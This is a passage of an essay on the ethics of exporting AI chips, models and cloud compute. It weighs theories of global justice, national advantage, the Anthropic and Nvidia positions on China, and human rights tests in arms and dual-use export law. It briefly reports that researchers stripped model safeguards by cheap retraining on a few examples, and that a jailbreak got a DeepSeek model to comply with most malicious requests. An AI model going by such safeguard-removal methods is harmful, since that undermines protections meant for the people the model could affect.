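Valentini also thinks that a system of rules can coerce people when no single agent does. The WTO's standards have become so dominant that a country outside it can hardly trade, and some people would be freer under different rules. It can therefore coerce as a system of rules, even though it only adds to countries' options when viewed as an organisation they are invited to join. By that measure, export controls, patents and cloud contracts together surely amount to a coercive system, as does almost every large institution. She accepts that a would-be dictator is coerced by having to live in a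 democracy and is owed an explanation, though one is easy to give.

The essay therefore needs the further premise that nobody can justify the controls to the people subject to them. This is plausible when the diffusion rule caps an elected government's chip imports without any assessment of that government's intentions, but not when an army wants the chips for an invasion.

Valentini's remedies for the world economy include fairer bargaining at the WTO and tighter limits on farm subsidies. The equivalent for export controls would be to make individual assessments, publish reasons, and give affected countries some say in the rules. How much the rich must share is less clear. In *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate*, Valentini (2014) restates her view that justice requires more than assistance to the poor but less than full equality across borders. She was answering Tan (2014), who argues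 in *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion* that she hasn't shown why her argument should stop short of equality.

### Claims on shared resources

The essay's remaining argument is that interdependence gives everyone a claim to a fair share of essential resources, and that AI, though people made it, increasingly works like a natural resource. This merges two arguments that Charles Beitz (1979) kept separate in *Political Theory and International Relations*.

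Beitz's argument about natural resources doesn't rely on interdependence. It starts from the claim that nobody deserves the oil under their feet. Beitz borrows a thought experiment from John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, and adds that they don't know their country either. He thinks they would insist on sharing resources so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. The argument depends on resources being "out there" before anyone has a special claim to them. Engineers had to invent and make chips, so the argument covers at most the minerals that go into them.

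Beitz's argument from interdependence fits AI better and needs no comparison with oil. Trade, investment and international rules produce benefits and burdens that wouldn't exist if countries were self-sufficient. He concludes that Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off, should apply to the whole world. In the invented example, Beitz would continue past 120 and 40, improving the position of the poorest people until further transfers left them worse off, perhaps by discouraging production. This is a duty to give, and it could require rich countries to supply AI at a loss.

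It is also the hardest duty to carry out, because no world authority can make everyone contribute. Beitz replies that people could eventually create the missing institutions, so their absence doesn't refute the ideal. But he also points out that fair institutions assure each contributor that others are contributing too. Without that assurance, a single supplier can reasonably object to carrying the whole burden, though this hardly excuses doing nothing.

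### Innovations that spread too slowly

Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, try to avoid choosing between theories of justice. Under most theories, extreme, undeserved deprivation is unjust, so an innovation that could relieve it should reach the people who need it. They add two dangers that can arise even among people who aren't poor. People who have a powerful innovation may use it to dominate politics, and people without it may be shut out of the most important kinds of work. They compare this exclusion to disability. If most people took drugs that let them cooperate in new and very productive ways, anyone without the drugs would in effect become disabled. Their exclusion would be unjust even if they were otherwise comfortable, just as it is unjust to exclude a wheelchair user from a courthouse by not building a ramp. An engineering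 firm without access to frontier models could be shut out in a similar way if its clients came to expect work that only those models can do.

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. If a company's product was spreading too slowly, the institute would warn the company privately, then publicly, and finally authorise governments to license other producers without its consent. Each licence would cover particular countries for perhaps one to ten years. The institute would pay the company a fair price, high enough to avoid discouraging invention but below the full monopoly price, which would reward the behaviour the institute was trying to stop. An assembly of perhaps 32 members would decide, with eight each from rich countries, developing countries, charities and innovating firms. Immediate action would need a large majority overall and a majority in three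 of the four groups. Governments could not punish a country for using a licence, for example by threatening its aid.

This amounts to a duty to sell on fair terms, enforced by the loss of exclusive rights. It suits medicines because a competent factory can copy a pill once it has permission. It would do less for chips, since few companies could make them even with permission. For a closed model, a compulsory licence would have to include the weights, which nobody could get back when the licence expired. The proposal deals with companies that hold out for monopoly prices, but it has no procedure for a government that refuses for security reasons.

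International law recognises a related claim. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) gives everyone a right to enjoy "the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets this right, together with governments' duties to spread science and encourage cooperation across borders. Achermann and Besson's *International cooperation under the human right to science* quotes the treaty's wording on cooperation, in which governments "recognize" the benefits of scientific contacts. Governments can recognise those benefits without promising to supply chips, so the treaty supports a duty to cooperate and not to obstruct research more clearly than a duty to supply a given product. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States, which controls most of the chips,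 has only signed it, so the duty binds China and not the United States.

### A people and its government

Qatar's residents may have a claim to the benefits of AI, but it doesn't follow that anyone owes chips to QAI, the state-owned firm. Beitz applies his principle to persons and says it doesn't necessarily require transfers from rich countries as such to poor countries as such. In his view, governments have a role only because they are usually best placed to carry out the transfers.

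In *Economic Statecraft* (2019), a book on sanctions and conditional aid, the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that people have a presumptive right to trade across borders, so whoever blocks a sale has to justify it. But a government that uses what it buys to violate rights has no valid complaint when a sale is refused. Fabre sees a government that receives aid as a trustee for its citizens, so donors can attach conditions to make sure the aid reaches those citizens, or bypass the government altogether. She thinks donors should defer to the recipient community where people reasonably disagree about which policy would help, because outsiders have often been arrogant and wrong.

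Some AI transfers can bypass a government. For example, a supplier could give a clinic or a university an account on an online model. But a data centre needs land, electricity and permits, so the state will nearly always have some power over it.

Fabre also argues that when the evidence is unclear, governments should lean against sanctions, because doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Christian Barry, reviewing the book, replies that a state which lets its companies trade with an abusive regime does more than fail to prevent harm, because it helps to sustain the regime by upholding the deals. If he is right, caution is not a reason to prefer either selling or refusing, and an official has to compare the harm each would do.

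Even honest governments differ in what they can do with technology. The Cairo Review criticizes export controls but accepts that a society's prosperity depends mainly on the quality of its own institutions, and that access to AI is valuable mainly where a country can use it well. A diagnostic model, for example, does little for a district with no clinic. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026) puts hardware first, because a country without chips can't build its own large models, however good its training and regulation. The two views are compatible, since a country that wants to train a frontier model needs compute first, while one that wants to use an existing model may gain more from teachers and reliable electricity. Neither view gives an exporter a reason to refuse a country with weak institutions. Low benefits make a sale less urgent but don't make it harmful, and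 countries often improve their institutions by learning to use new tools.

### Justice and security

Governments that restrict AI usually say they are balancing openness against national security. The Cairo Review objects that claims of justice may be strict requirements, which it would be a mistake to weigh against other interests. It compares AI controls with the period after September 2001, when governments balanced civil liberties against security and a sense of crisis clouded their judgment.

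The objection succeeds against some tradeoffs. If a country has a right to fair treatment, an exporter can't override it just to earn more or hold back a commercial rival. But people also have a right to physical safety, as Christensen argues, so someone whom a hostile army might kill with the help of exported chips has a claim of justice too. When strict claims conflict, their strictness doesn't settle which should give way. The essay ends with a call for governments to restrict only "truly strategic technologies", and they can't identify those without comparing the harm a restriction prevents with the harm it causes.

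Fabre offers a more usable standard. She argues that human rights are stringent but other rights can defeat them, and that a restriction has to be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to work. The last condition matters a great deal for export controls. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong model under the controls. Neither fact proves that the controls failed, since China might have advanced faster without them. But if a determined army can evade a restriction and a university can't, the restriction is hard to justify to the university. American officials might answer that a lead for democracies makes everyone safer, including the university. That is at least the right kind of answer, because it appeals to the interests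 of the people who are denied the technology.

### Proposals for sharing AI

Access to compute is very uneven. According to a 2024 count cited by Gomes, only 39 countries had a cloud region, an area where cloud companies run data centres for public hire. Only 30 had one with the specialised chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. By another estimate he cites, the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent.

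Countries could respond by pooling their resources. The Cairo Review recommends that governments in the Middle East and North Africa set up shared research centres and buy AI infrastructure together. Suppliers would only have to allow the purchase, so even someone who accepts only a duty not to obstruct could support the plan. The members would still need export licences, and a supplier worried about one member might refuse them all.

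Rich countries could also subsidise access to monitored cloud services. Gomes thinks this would keep more activity auditable than a plain refusal would. It comes closer to what a duty to give would require, but the customer gives up independence and its data pass through a foreign company.

Open weights avoid that dependence. A ministry or a start-up can download a trained model, adapt it to a local language and run a small version on ordinary servers. The developer has already paid for the training, which is what poorer countries can least afford. People can also get the weights without going through their government, although its police can download them too. For countries without large data centres, open weights are probably the most valuable transfer now available, and they cost the developer little beyond lost sales.

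The danger is that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers did this for less than 20 cents by retraining models on as few as ten examples. The method also worked on a closed model whose developer let customers retrain it, he points out, so keeping weights secret doesn't solve the problem by itself. But the developer of a closed model can at least withdraw the retraining service. Gomes proposes adding safeguards to the chips, including built-in checks on what they run, under an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. His evidence that restrictions push users out of sight is mostly smuggling cases and the growth of local use. It shows that some people evade controls, but not that the controls increase the total risk.

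China has made sharing AI part of its diplomacy. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. That September China announced an action plan offering them help with digital infrastructure and training, including ten workshops or seminars by the end of 2025. The United States had sponsored its own resolution in March 2024 that also called for closing digital divides between countries, and it now also has its AI export packages to offer. Both governments want influence, but that doesn't disqualify their offers, since a patient benefits from a better diagnosis whatever the donor's motive.

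Who benefits and what the recipient has to accept matter more. A Chinese course that teaches nurses to use a diagnostic model is easy to justify, and the nurses keep the skill if relations with Beijing worsen. Teaching police to track a government's critics would be wrong even if Americans ran the course. Ten workshops also cost very little, so on Beitz's view they would barely begin to meet a rich country's obligations. The American packages may provide more capable models, but mostly to countries that can pay, and Malawi can't match what Qatar offered. Unless somebody subsidises the poorest buyers, selling to every country does nothing for the people with the strongest claim.

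In his account of power in trade, Beitz calls a party vulnerable if it would lose a great deal by ending a relationship, and observes that the less vulnerable side can get its way by threatening to leave. A country is vulnerable if it runs its hospitals on an American online model, or if its only data centre depends on Chinese engineers and spare parts. American allies discovered their own vulnerability in June 2026, when they lost access to two frontier models. Chinese developers have released strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen family, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy on a server in Lusaka. A government that keeps such a copy has less to fear from an American cut-off, and access to American services gives it some protection if its Chinese supplier makes demands.

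## Moral defences of national advantage

Officials can have moral reasons for putting the exporting country first. Some believe a government has a moral duty to favour its own people. Others think that basing trade policy on moral judgements does more harm than good among rival states, or that the whole world is better off if their country leads. Any of these beliefs would give the national advantage test a moral basis, but they justify different exports.

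### What a government owes its own citizens

A government gets its power and money from its citizens and holds both on their behalf, much as a lawyer acts for a client. A lawyer who drops a good defence because the other side seems more deserving betrays the client, even if the lawyer is right. Similarly, a trade minister who gives up jobs at home to help people abroad is giving away something that belongs to the citizens.

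The best version of this argument starts from everyone's interests, without assuming that citizens matter more than foreigners. Officials in Washington know little about what people in Lusaka need, and people in Lusaka can't vote them out. People probably do better if each government looks after one population and answers to it than if every government is responsible for everybody. Special duties to citizens are then a way of dividing up the work of looking after everyone, and even someone who accepts the moral test can agree that governments should usually favour their own citizens.

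This justification also limits the duty. Dividing up the work does nothing for people whose own government tortures them, and it gives no other government a reason to equip the torturer. Similarly, lawyers may fight hard for a client but may not threaten witnesses. Citizens also can't authorise their government to do whatever would benefit them. Nobody may help to torture a stranger for money, so a million people can't authorise their government to do so.

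Defenders of national advantage can argue that governments may do many things that private citizens may not, such as collecting taxes and fighting wars. But a government can justify a war only by the need to protect people from a serious threat, and an exporter that wants only revenue faces no such threat. A government's special duties to its own citizens are a much better reason to protect their security than to pursue national wealth or influence.

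Selling the invented surveillance system added 55.2 units of expected harm abroad. If the sale brought the exporter's citizens 5 units of benefit, an official could approve it only by counting a unit for a citizen as more than 11 times a unit for a foreigner. If it brought them 50 units, a weight of just over 1.1 would be enough. Christensen's heart example still counts against accepting torture abroad for profits at home. Special duties to citizens are a more persuasive reason for withholding something useful than for selling something harmful. A government that keeps scarce chips for its own hospitals makes a foreign hospital wait, but it doesn't give anyone the means to hurt patients.

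Companies have begun to speak of such duties too. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". A company is a less obvious trustee than a government, because the public didn't elect it and many of its customers live abroad. Anthropic also describes its mission as helping humanity through the transition to powerful AI, so to hold both views it has to show that American security is good for humanity.

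### Acting among states that won't hold back

Realism, a school of thought in international relations, starts from the absence of a world government. Realists argue that because nobody can make states keep their promises, each has to rely on its own strength and expect rivals to take whatever it gives up. Donald Trump put the idea bluntly when he rejected calls to slow AI development, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

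The inconsequence argument defends a single sale, whereas realists object to moralised trade as a general policy. They expect a state that keeps refusing customers on moral grounds to lose trade and allies, and eventually the strength it would need to enforce any standard. They also think that moral language corrupts policy, because officials apply it to enemies and exempt friends until buyers treat it as a pretext. It also makes bargaining harder, since governments can compromise over a tariff more easily than with something they have called evil. An exporter that openly pursues limited interests might therefore do less damage than one that zealously pursues a moral cause.

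China's response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates the worry about pretexts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development, coordinated first among democracies and later with authoritarian governments. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". The newspaper had its own reasons to object, but anyone who gains from a rule will struggle to convince those who lose from it that it is impartial.

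Realists are right that a state has good reason to keep up its defences if rivals won't hold back, but selling tracking software to a secret police force rarely makes the seller safer. National security can also be a pretext. A Yale legal scholar argues in *Export Control as National Security Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that national security concerns state power more than people's safety. On this view, controls restrict who may use a technology and neglect its harmful uses. Dropping moral language would not make officials honest. A more practical safeguard is to apply the same written conditions to friends and enemies, and to check whether the exporter ever accepts a loss to uphold them.

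Restraint doesn't always require trust. Kumari reports that Amodei would limit any agreement with Beijing to promises that each side can verify, or that are too narrow for a breach to give either side a decisive military advantage. One of his suggested starting points is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A realist could accept such an agreement, and suppliers could agree on a similarly narrow set of tools that none of them will sell.

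### A lead for democracies

If a democratic lead in AI protects people everywhere, the national advantage test and the moral test will often give the same result, at least for the leading democracy. Anthropic has defended this view at length.

In January 2026, as Washington moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that such sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is 'crazy'* notes that the H200 was more than two years old but would be the most advanced AI chip that Chinese customers could legally import. The comparison is loose, since chips have many peaceful uses, but his reasons don't depend on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines AI systems equivalent to 100 million geniuses, ten million of whom could work on military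 strategy and ten million more on making drones. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the equivalent of a major 2028 release only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does neither. Chinese models trail by a few months, and they spread through poorer countries via Huawei and Alibaba data centres because they are cheap and good enough.

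Anthropic prefers the first future partly because powerful AI could make repression easier. Rulers have always needed people to watch and arrest others, which has limited how much they could repress, and AI could do much of that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine face recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring, and to Chinese exports that have helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

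The rest of the case is that a larger lead gives developers more time for safety work. When two countries are nearly level, companies have reason to skip tests and governments have reason to avoid new rules. If American developers are six months ahead and stop for a year of safety work while Chinese developers continue at the same speed, the Americans end up six months behind. With an eighteen-month lead, they could do the same work and still be six months ahead. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on making models behave as people intend could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He does not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead, but he thinks that widening it over three to five years could create an opportunity to negotiate limits with China.

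His wider plan is a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had already barred any customer more than half owned by firms from China or other excluded places, wherever the customer operates. The company argued that authoritarian governments can force such firms to share data or help intelligence services. It also gave a partly commercial reason, that the firms might use its models to compete with American and allied technology companies.

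TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the bar could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic's policies also serve its business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation protects its product. The paper on 2028 also recommends that Washington promote American AI abroad, which is what Anthropic sells. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was leading the AI race and preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion potential market. These interests are a reason to check each step of Anthropic's argument, though they don't make the argument wrong. Amodei has himself named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

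### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the nuclear comparison "lunacy". He thinks China could eventually make comparable chips, so a ban would split the AI industry in two without stopping Chinese progress, according to IndraStra's *Nvidia CEO Defends Chip Sales to China Amid US Export Tensions* (2026). By his count, about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and he told an interviewer that not having them build on American technology is a mistake (Fortune, 2025).

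Huang argues that developers write software for the chips they can get, so if Chinese developers use Huawei's chips, Chinese models will run best on them. Countries that adopt the models will then have a reason to buy the chips too. *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), a summary of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that he cited the collapse of American telecom exports after Huawei's rise as a warning. Huang's company, Nvidia, would earn money from the sales he recommends.

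Huang agrees that Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Rubin, should not go to China and that America should have a head start, Wccftech reports. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how old a chip has to be before China may buy it. In May 2026, however, Huang said that China had all the chips it needed and that Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If so, new sales would add little to China's military power, but Chinese developers would also have little reason to return to Nvidia. He could answer that they will return for better chips, but Amodei doesn't want them to have better chips.

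Supporters of wide exports often say that exports spread the exporter's standards. For Nvidia, this mainly means technical standards such as CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the race is about "which stack the world runs on". A stack is the layers of hardware and software beneath an application. A popular stack brings America revenue and perhaps leverage, but it doesn't make its users behave better, because police can track dissidents with CUDA as easily as with other software.

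Developers can build moral standards into models, though not into chips, by training the models to refuse some requests. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. However, buyers can alter the models they receive. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding mentions that the American company Perplexity offered a DeepSeek model retrained to remove its censorship. Ding also compares the fear that Chinese technology will spread authoritarianism with the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy, which it failed to do in China, Russia or Iran.

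Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to American advantage but support opposite policies on China. They differ over which advantage matters and how soon. Anthropic cares most about having the best models by about 2028. Nvidia's Huang cares about keeping developers on American hardware, a position a country can lose slowly and may find hard to regain. Ding explains why the timing matters. If AI transforms military power within a few years, slowing China now is worth a lot, and the harm from pushing it to make its own chips comes later. If the change takes a decade or more, China may have its own chips before export controls have achieved much.

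Washington could also combine the two approaches by restricting sales to China and selling widely elsewhere. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, would export advanced compute, "just not to China", and Anthropic likewise supports American exports to other countries. The choice about China would still depend on predictions that the national advantage test can't supply. The test also omits some of the people affected. Anthropic's argument includes the interests of people under surveillance in Xinjiang, but Huang's doesn't, and neither includes those of patients in Wuhan whose hospitals could use better chips.

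### Whether a lead protects anyone

The claim that an American lead benefits the world is a moral claim, and it needs evidence. Even if chip controls slow Chinese developers, which is disputed, the claim holds only if the lead limits repression and those ahead use the time they gain to improve safety.

The evidence on repression is mixed. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with technology it already had, so withholding the next generation of chips won't free anyone there. Face recognition also needs far less compute than a frontier model. Controls might still prevent something worse, such as systems that read and assess every private message, but that is a forecast. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances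 also matter, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A government that expects to fall permanently behind might become more dangerous in the meantime.

Anthropic could fairly reply that nobody can observe an authoritarian lead before it exists, and that waiting for proof could mean acting too late. That answers a demand for certainty, but the company still needs to give evidence for each step and account for the risk of provoking China.

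A more practical weakness of the time-for-safety argument is that a lead over China does nothing to slow the race among American companies. In September 2026, with those companies already ahead, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and proposes speed limits and outside evaluators for this reason. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord has encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same, so American developers may use some of the time well. But anyone who defends chip controls because they give developers time should also support a rule that makes developers use it for safety.

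Ding doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but can reduce it at higher levels. The model varies the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it is only weak evidence for his view. His better argument is that tighter chip controls could undermine cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic expects the opposite, because it thinks a large lead would improve America's bargaining position. The leader may have more to bargain with, but it also has less reason to accept limits on itself. Controls and cooperation can coexist to some extent. The United States kept its most advanced chips from China in 2026 and still set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

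### Judging a democracy by what it does

Anthropic's argument divides countries by political system, which is reasonable up to a point, because elections, courts and a free press help citizens to discover and stop abuses by their own government. They protect foreigners much less, since foreigners can't vote and often can't sue. The Yale scholar in Issues in Science and Technology recalls that American officials used the threat of communism during the Cold War to justify coups abroad and the suppression of speech and unions at home. America's constitution didn't prevent this, or the decision to arm Uzbekistan's abusive government after 2001.

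Amodei accepts that democracies need limits too. He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop American agencies from buying personal data for mass analysis. According to The Decoder, he says democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". The same article reports that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a company that helps the US immigration agency track migrants. The partnership doesn't prove that Anthropic's models tracked anyone, but it shows why a developer who relies on the difference between democracies and autocracies has to watch what its own government does with the technology.

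If repression is the reason to refuse China, exporters should apply the same standard to allies, including friendly monarchies. Under Amodei's plan, members of the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression. The United States rewarded the Emirates with chips for fighting beside it, which is a different condition, and Anthropic itself has taken Gulf investment. Defenders might reply that a coalition of flawless governments would be too small to matter. Amodei would admit less democratic countries once they are prepared to meet the standards. That could work if countries receive chips only after they improve, but a government that already has the chips has less reason to improve.

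### An emergency without an end

Anthropic says there is only a limited time to act. In early 2025 it expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. By May 2026 it was planning for 2028. Ding objects that transformative AI always seems to be two years away. This is partly unfair, because 2028 falls within Anthropic's original range and AI progress sped up sharply in 2026. His doubt that armies will adopt new capabilities within weeks is better supported, because electricity took decades to change armies. He grants, though, that AI could spread faster if it improves itself.

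Even if the danger is urgent, Anthropic doesn't say when the emergency would end. It cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, because it expects the contest to continue. It treats the controls' success as a reason to extend them and China's progress as a reason to close loopholes, so neither result would lead it to relax them. Many features of today's export controls date from the 1940s, and officials given exceptional powers for two years may keep them for decades.

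Defenders can answer that some dangers are permanent, and few people think that controls on nuclear weapons material should lapse because they are old. This is a good reply, but defenders who use it can no longer justify controls on AI as a response to a brief emergency. They have to justify the lasting harm that permanent controls would do, including to Chinese people who have no part in repression.

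Governments could reduce the problem by giving each restriction an expiry date and naming in advance what would justify lifting it, such as a verified agreement on testing dangerous models. Somebody other than the companies that gain from the restriction should judge whether China has met the condition. Amodei's three to five years could serve as a first deadline. If Washington has a wider lead by then and still hasn't tried to negotiate limits, it will be hard to claim that the lead was meant to make such limits possible.

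## What export rules ask: human rights tests and national interest tests

Many governments have promised in writing to refuse some exports on moral grounds. Most of these promises cover weapons, and some cover equipment that police might misuse. The United States now also has a programme to promote AI exports, and its officials choose the products based on the national interest.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

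The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and more than 110 states have joined it. Each state's own licensing officials apply the treaty's tests.

Article 6 prohibits some transfers outright, whatever the benefit to the exporter. A government may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or the government's other treaty obligations. Nor may it authorise one if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, such as attacks directed against civilians. But governments seldom know in advance what a buyer will do with a particular shipment, so they can approve a very dangerous sale without breaching this article.

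Article 7 covers sales that Article 6 allows. The official must assess whether the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use the arms for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, for terrorism, or for organised crime. Safeguards such as extra assurances from the buyer may reduce the danger. If an "overriding risk" remains, the government must refuse the sale.

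The treaty doesn't define "overriding". New Zealand declared that it would refuse a sale whenever it found a substantial risk. Another government could take the word to mean that the danger must outweigh the sale's contribution to peace and security. Under that reading, a useful ally might get weapons that an equally abusive country with no such ties would not. If a government learns something new after approving a sale, the treaty only encourages it to reassess.

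The treaty's tests bind China, which joined in 2020, but not the United States, which signed the treaty but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify it.

The treaty does not cover most AI. It applies to eight categories of weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and parts from which a buyer could assemble them. Data-centre chips and chatbots fall outside it. A model built into a missile is closer to the treaty's subject, but SIPRI notes that states still have not agreed which military and security uses of AI pose an overriding risk.

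### European rules on arms and surveillance

Since 2008, the members of the European Union have shared eight criteria for arms exports, set out in the Common Position. Under one, a government must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression, which includes torture and arbitrary detention, or for serious violations of the laws of war. Under another, officials consider whether the purchase would seriously hamper a poor country's development, including its provision of schools and clinics.

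Officials may also consider their own country's economic and industrial interests, but these must not affect how they apply the criteria. This is very close to the view that national advantage should determine export decisions only within moral limits.

Each government decides on its own licences, but one that refuses a licence must tell the other members why. For the next three years, any member considering an essentially identical sale must first consult the government that refused, and must explain its decision if it goes ahead. This makes the inconsequence argument harder to use within Europe. A government can't simply assume that a neighbour would make a sale it refused, because the neighbour would have to justify doing so.

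The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use technology mostly relies on control lists, but Article 5 also covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if officials tell it that the buyer may intend to use these items for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must report it, and officials then decide whether to require a licence. A company that checks badly has less to report, so this rule favours careless exporters.

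When a sale needs a licence, officials must take the Common Position's criteria into account. General-purpose chips and models will usually fall outside Article 5 because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. A member state can still choose to control other unlisted items on human rights grounds. Sending software abroad electronically is an export under the regulation, but online access is harder to classify because a customer who sends questions to a model on a European server may never receive the software.

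### Human rights in American export law

Congress wrote a human rights test into American law in the 1970s. The test barred security assistance and police equipment licences for governments engaged in a consistent pattern of gross violations of human rights. The president can make an exception by certifying that extraordinary circumstances exist. The test concerns the buyer's record, so a government can fail even if nobody knows how it would use a particular shipment.

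For dual-use exports, officials apply a test that concerns how the items will be used. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, they generally favour applications for "crime control" items, case by case, unless there is civil disorder in the country or region or a risk that the items will be used for human rights abuses. The policy's stated aims are to deter abuses, distance the United States from them, and avoid contributing to civil disorder. Deterrence depends on whether a refusal changes what the buyer does. Distancing is closer to the idea of complicity, because a country may want no part in an abuse it can't prevent.

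The US human rights test became broader in 2020. Officials had previously looked for evidence that the importing government might have violated human rights, but now a risk of abuse is enough, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) also extended human rights review to every item that needs a licence, except goods that the government controls because they are in short supply. The policy was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

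Officials can also put a particular buyer on the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to send that buyer anything covered by the regulations, and officials start from a presumption of refusal, according to Mondaq's *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights*. In 2019 the Commerce Department used the list against Chinese police bureaus and surveillance companies involved in repression in Xinjiang. In 2023 it made "protecting human rights worldwide" an explicit ground for listing. The department can also write to an individual exporter to require a licence for a specific item on the same ground.

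These powers are broad, but the ordinary human rights review starts only when some other rule already requires a licence. Officials who license chips for Qatar should therefore consider human rights, although the department's announcement of that deal didn't mention them. In November 2026 the government began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned, because it feared diversion. Human rights review now applies to those sales too, but if the smuggling stopped and the government lifted the requirement, the review would end, regardless of how the police in those countries behaved.

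Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the same rule removed the control-list entry for closed model weights that the diffusion rule had created. That entry would have brought weights under review as a class. An exporter of weights may still need a licence for another reason, such as the identity of the buyer or a direct order from the government.

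For cloud access, the new rule requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Compute counts as significant at roughly the combined power of 760 Nvidia H200 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the change only on national security grounds.

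The exceptions to the rule are also hard to explain on moral grounds. WilmerHale identifies one notable exception, for data centres that provide compute only for systems that recommend commercial products or content. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent a large amount of compute to recommend products, provided the exporter reports the arrangement, while a supplier must apply for a licence to provide the same amount to a Chinese hospital group training a diagnostic model. Officials probably chose recommendation systems because they are easy to define and have little military value. These reasons make sense under the national advantage test, but they don't account for how much the customer needs the compute.

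### A voluntary code

The Biden administration tried to get other suppliers to adopt similar standards. It launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at its first Summit for Democracy in 2021, and the participants agreed on a code of conduct in March 2023. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023), they promised to use export controls against buyers who could misuse dual-use technology for "serious violations or abuses of human rights", with a particular focus on surveillance tools.

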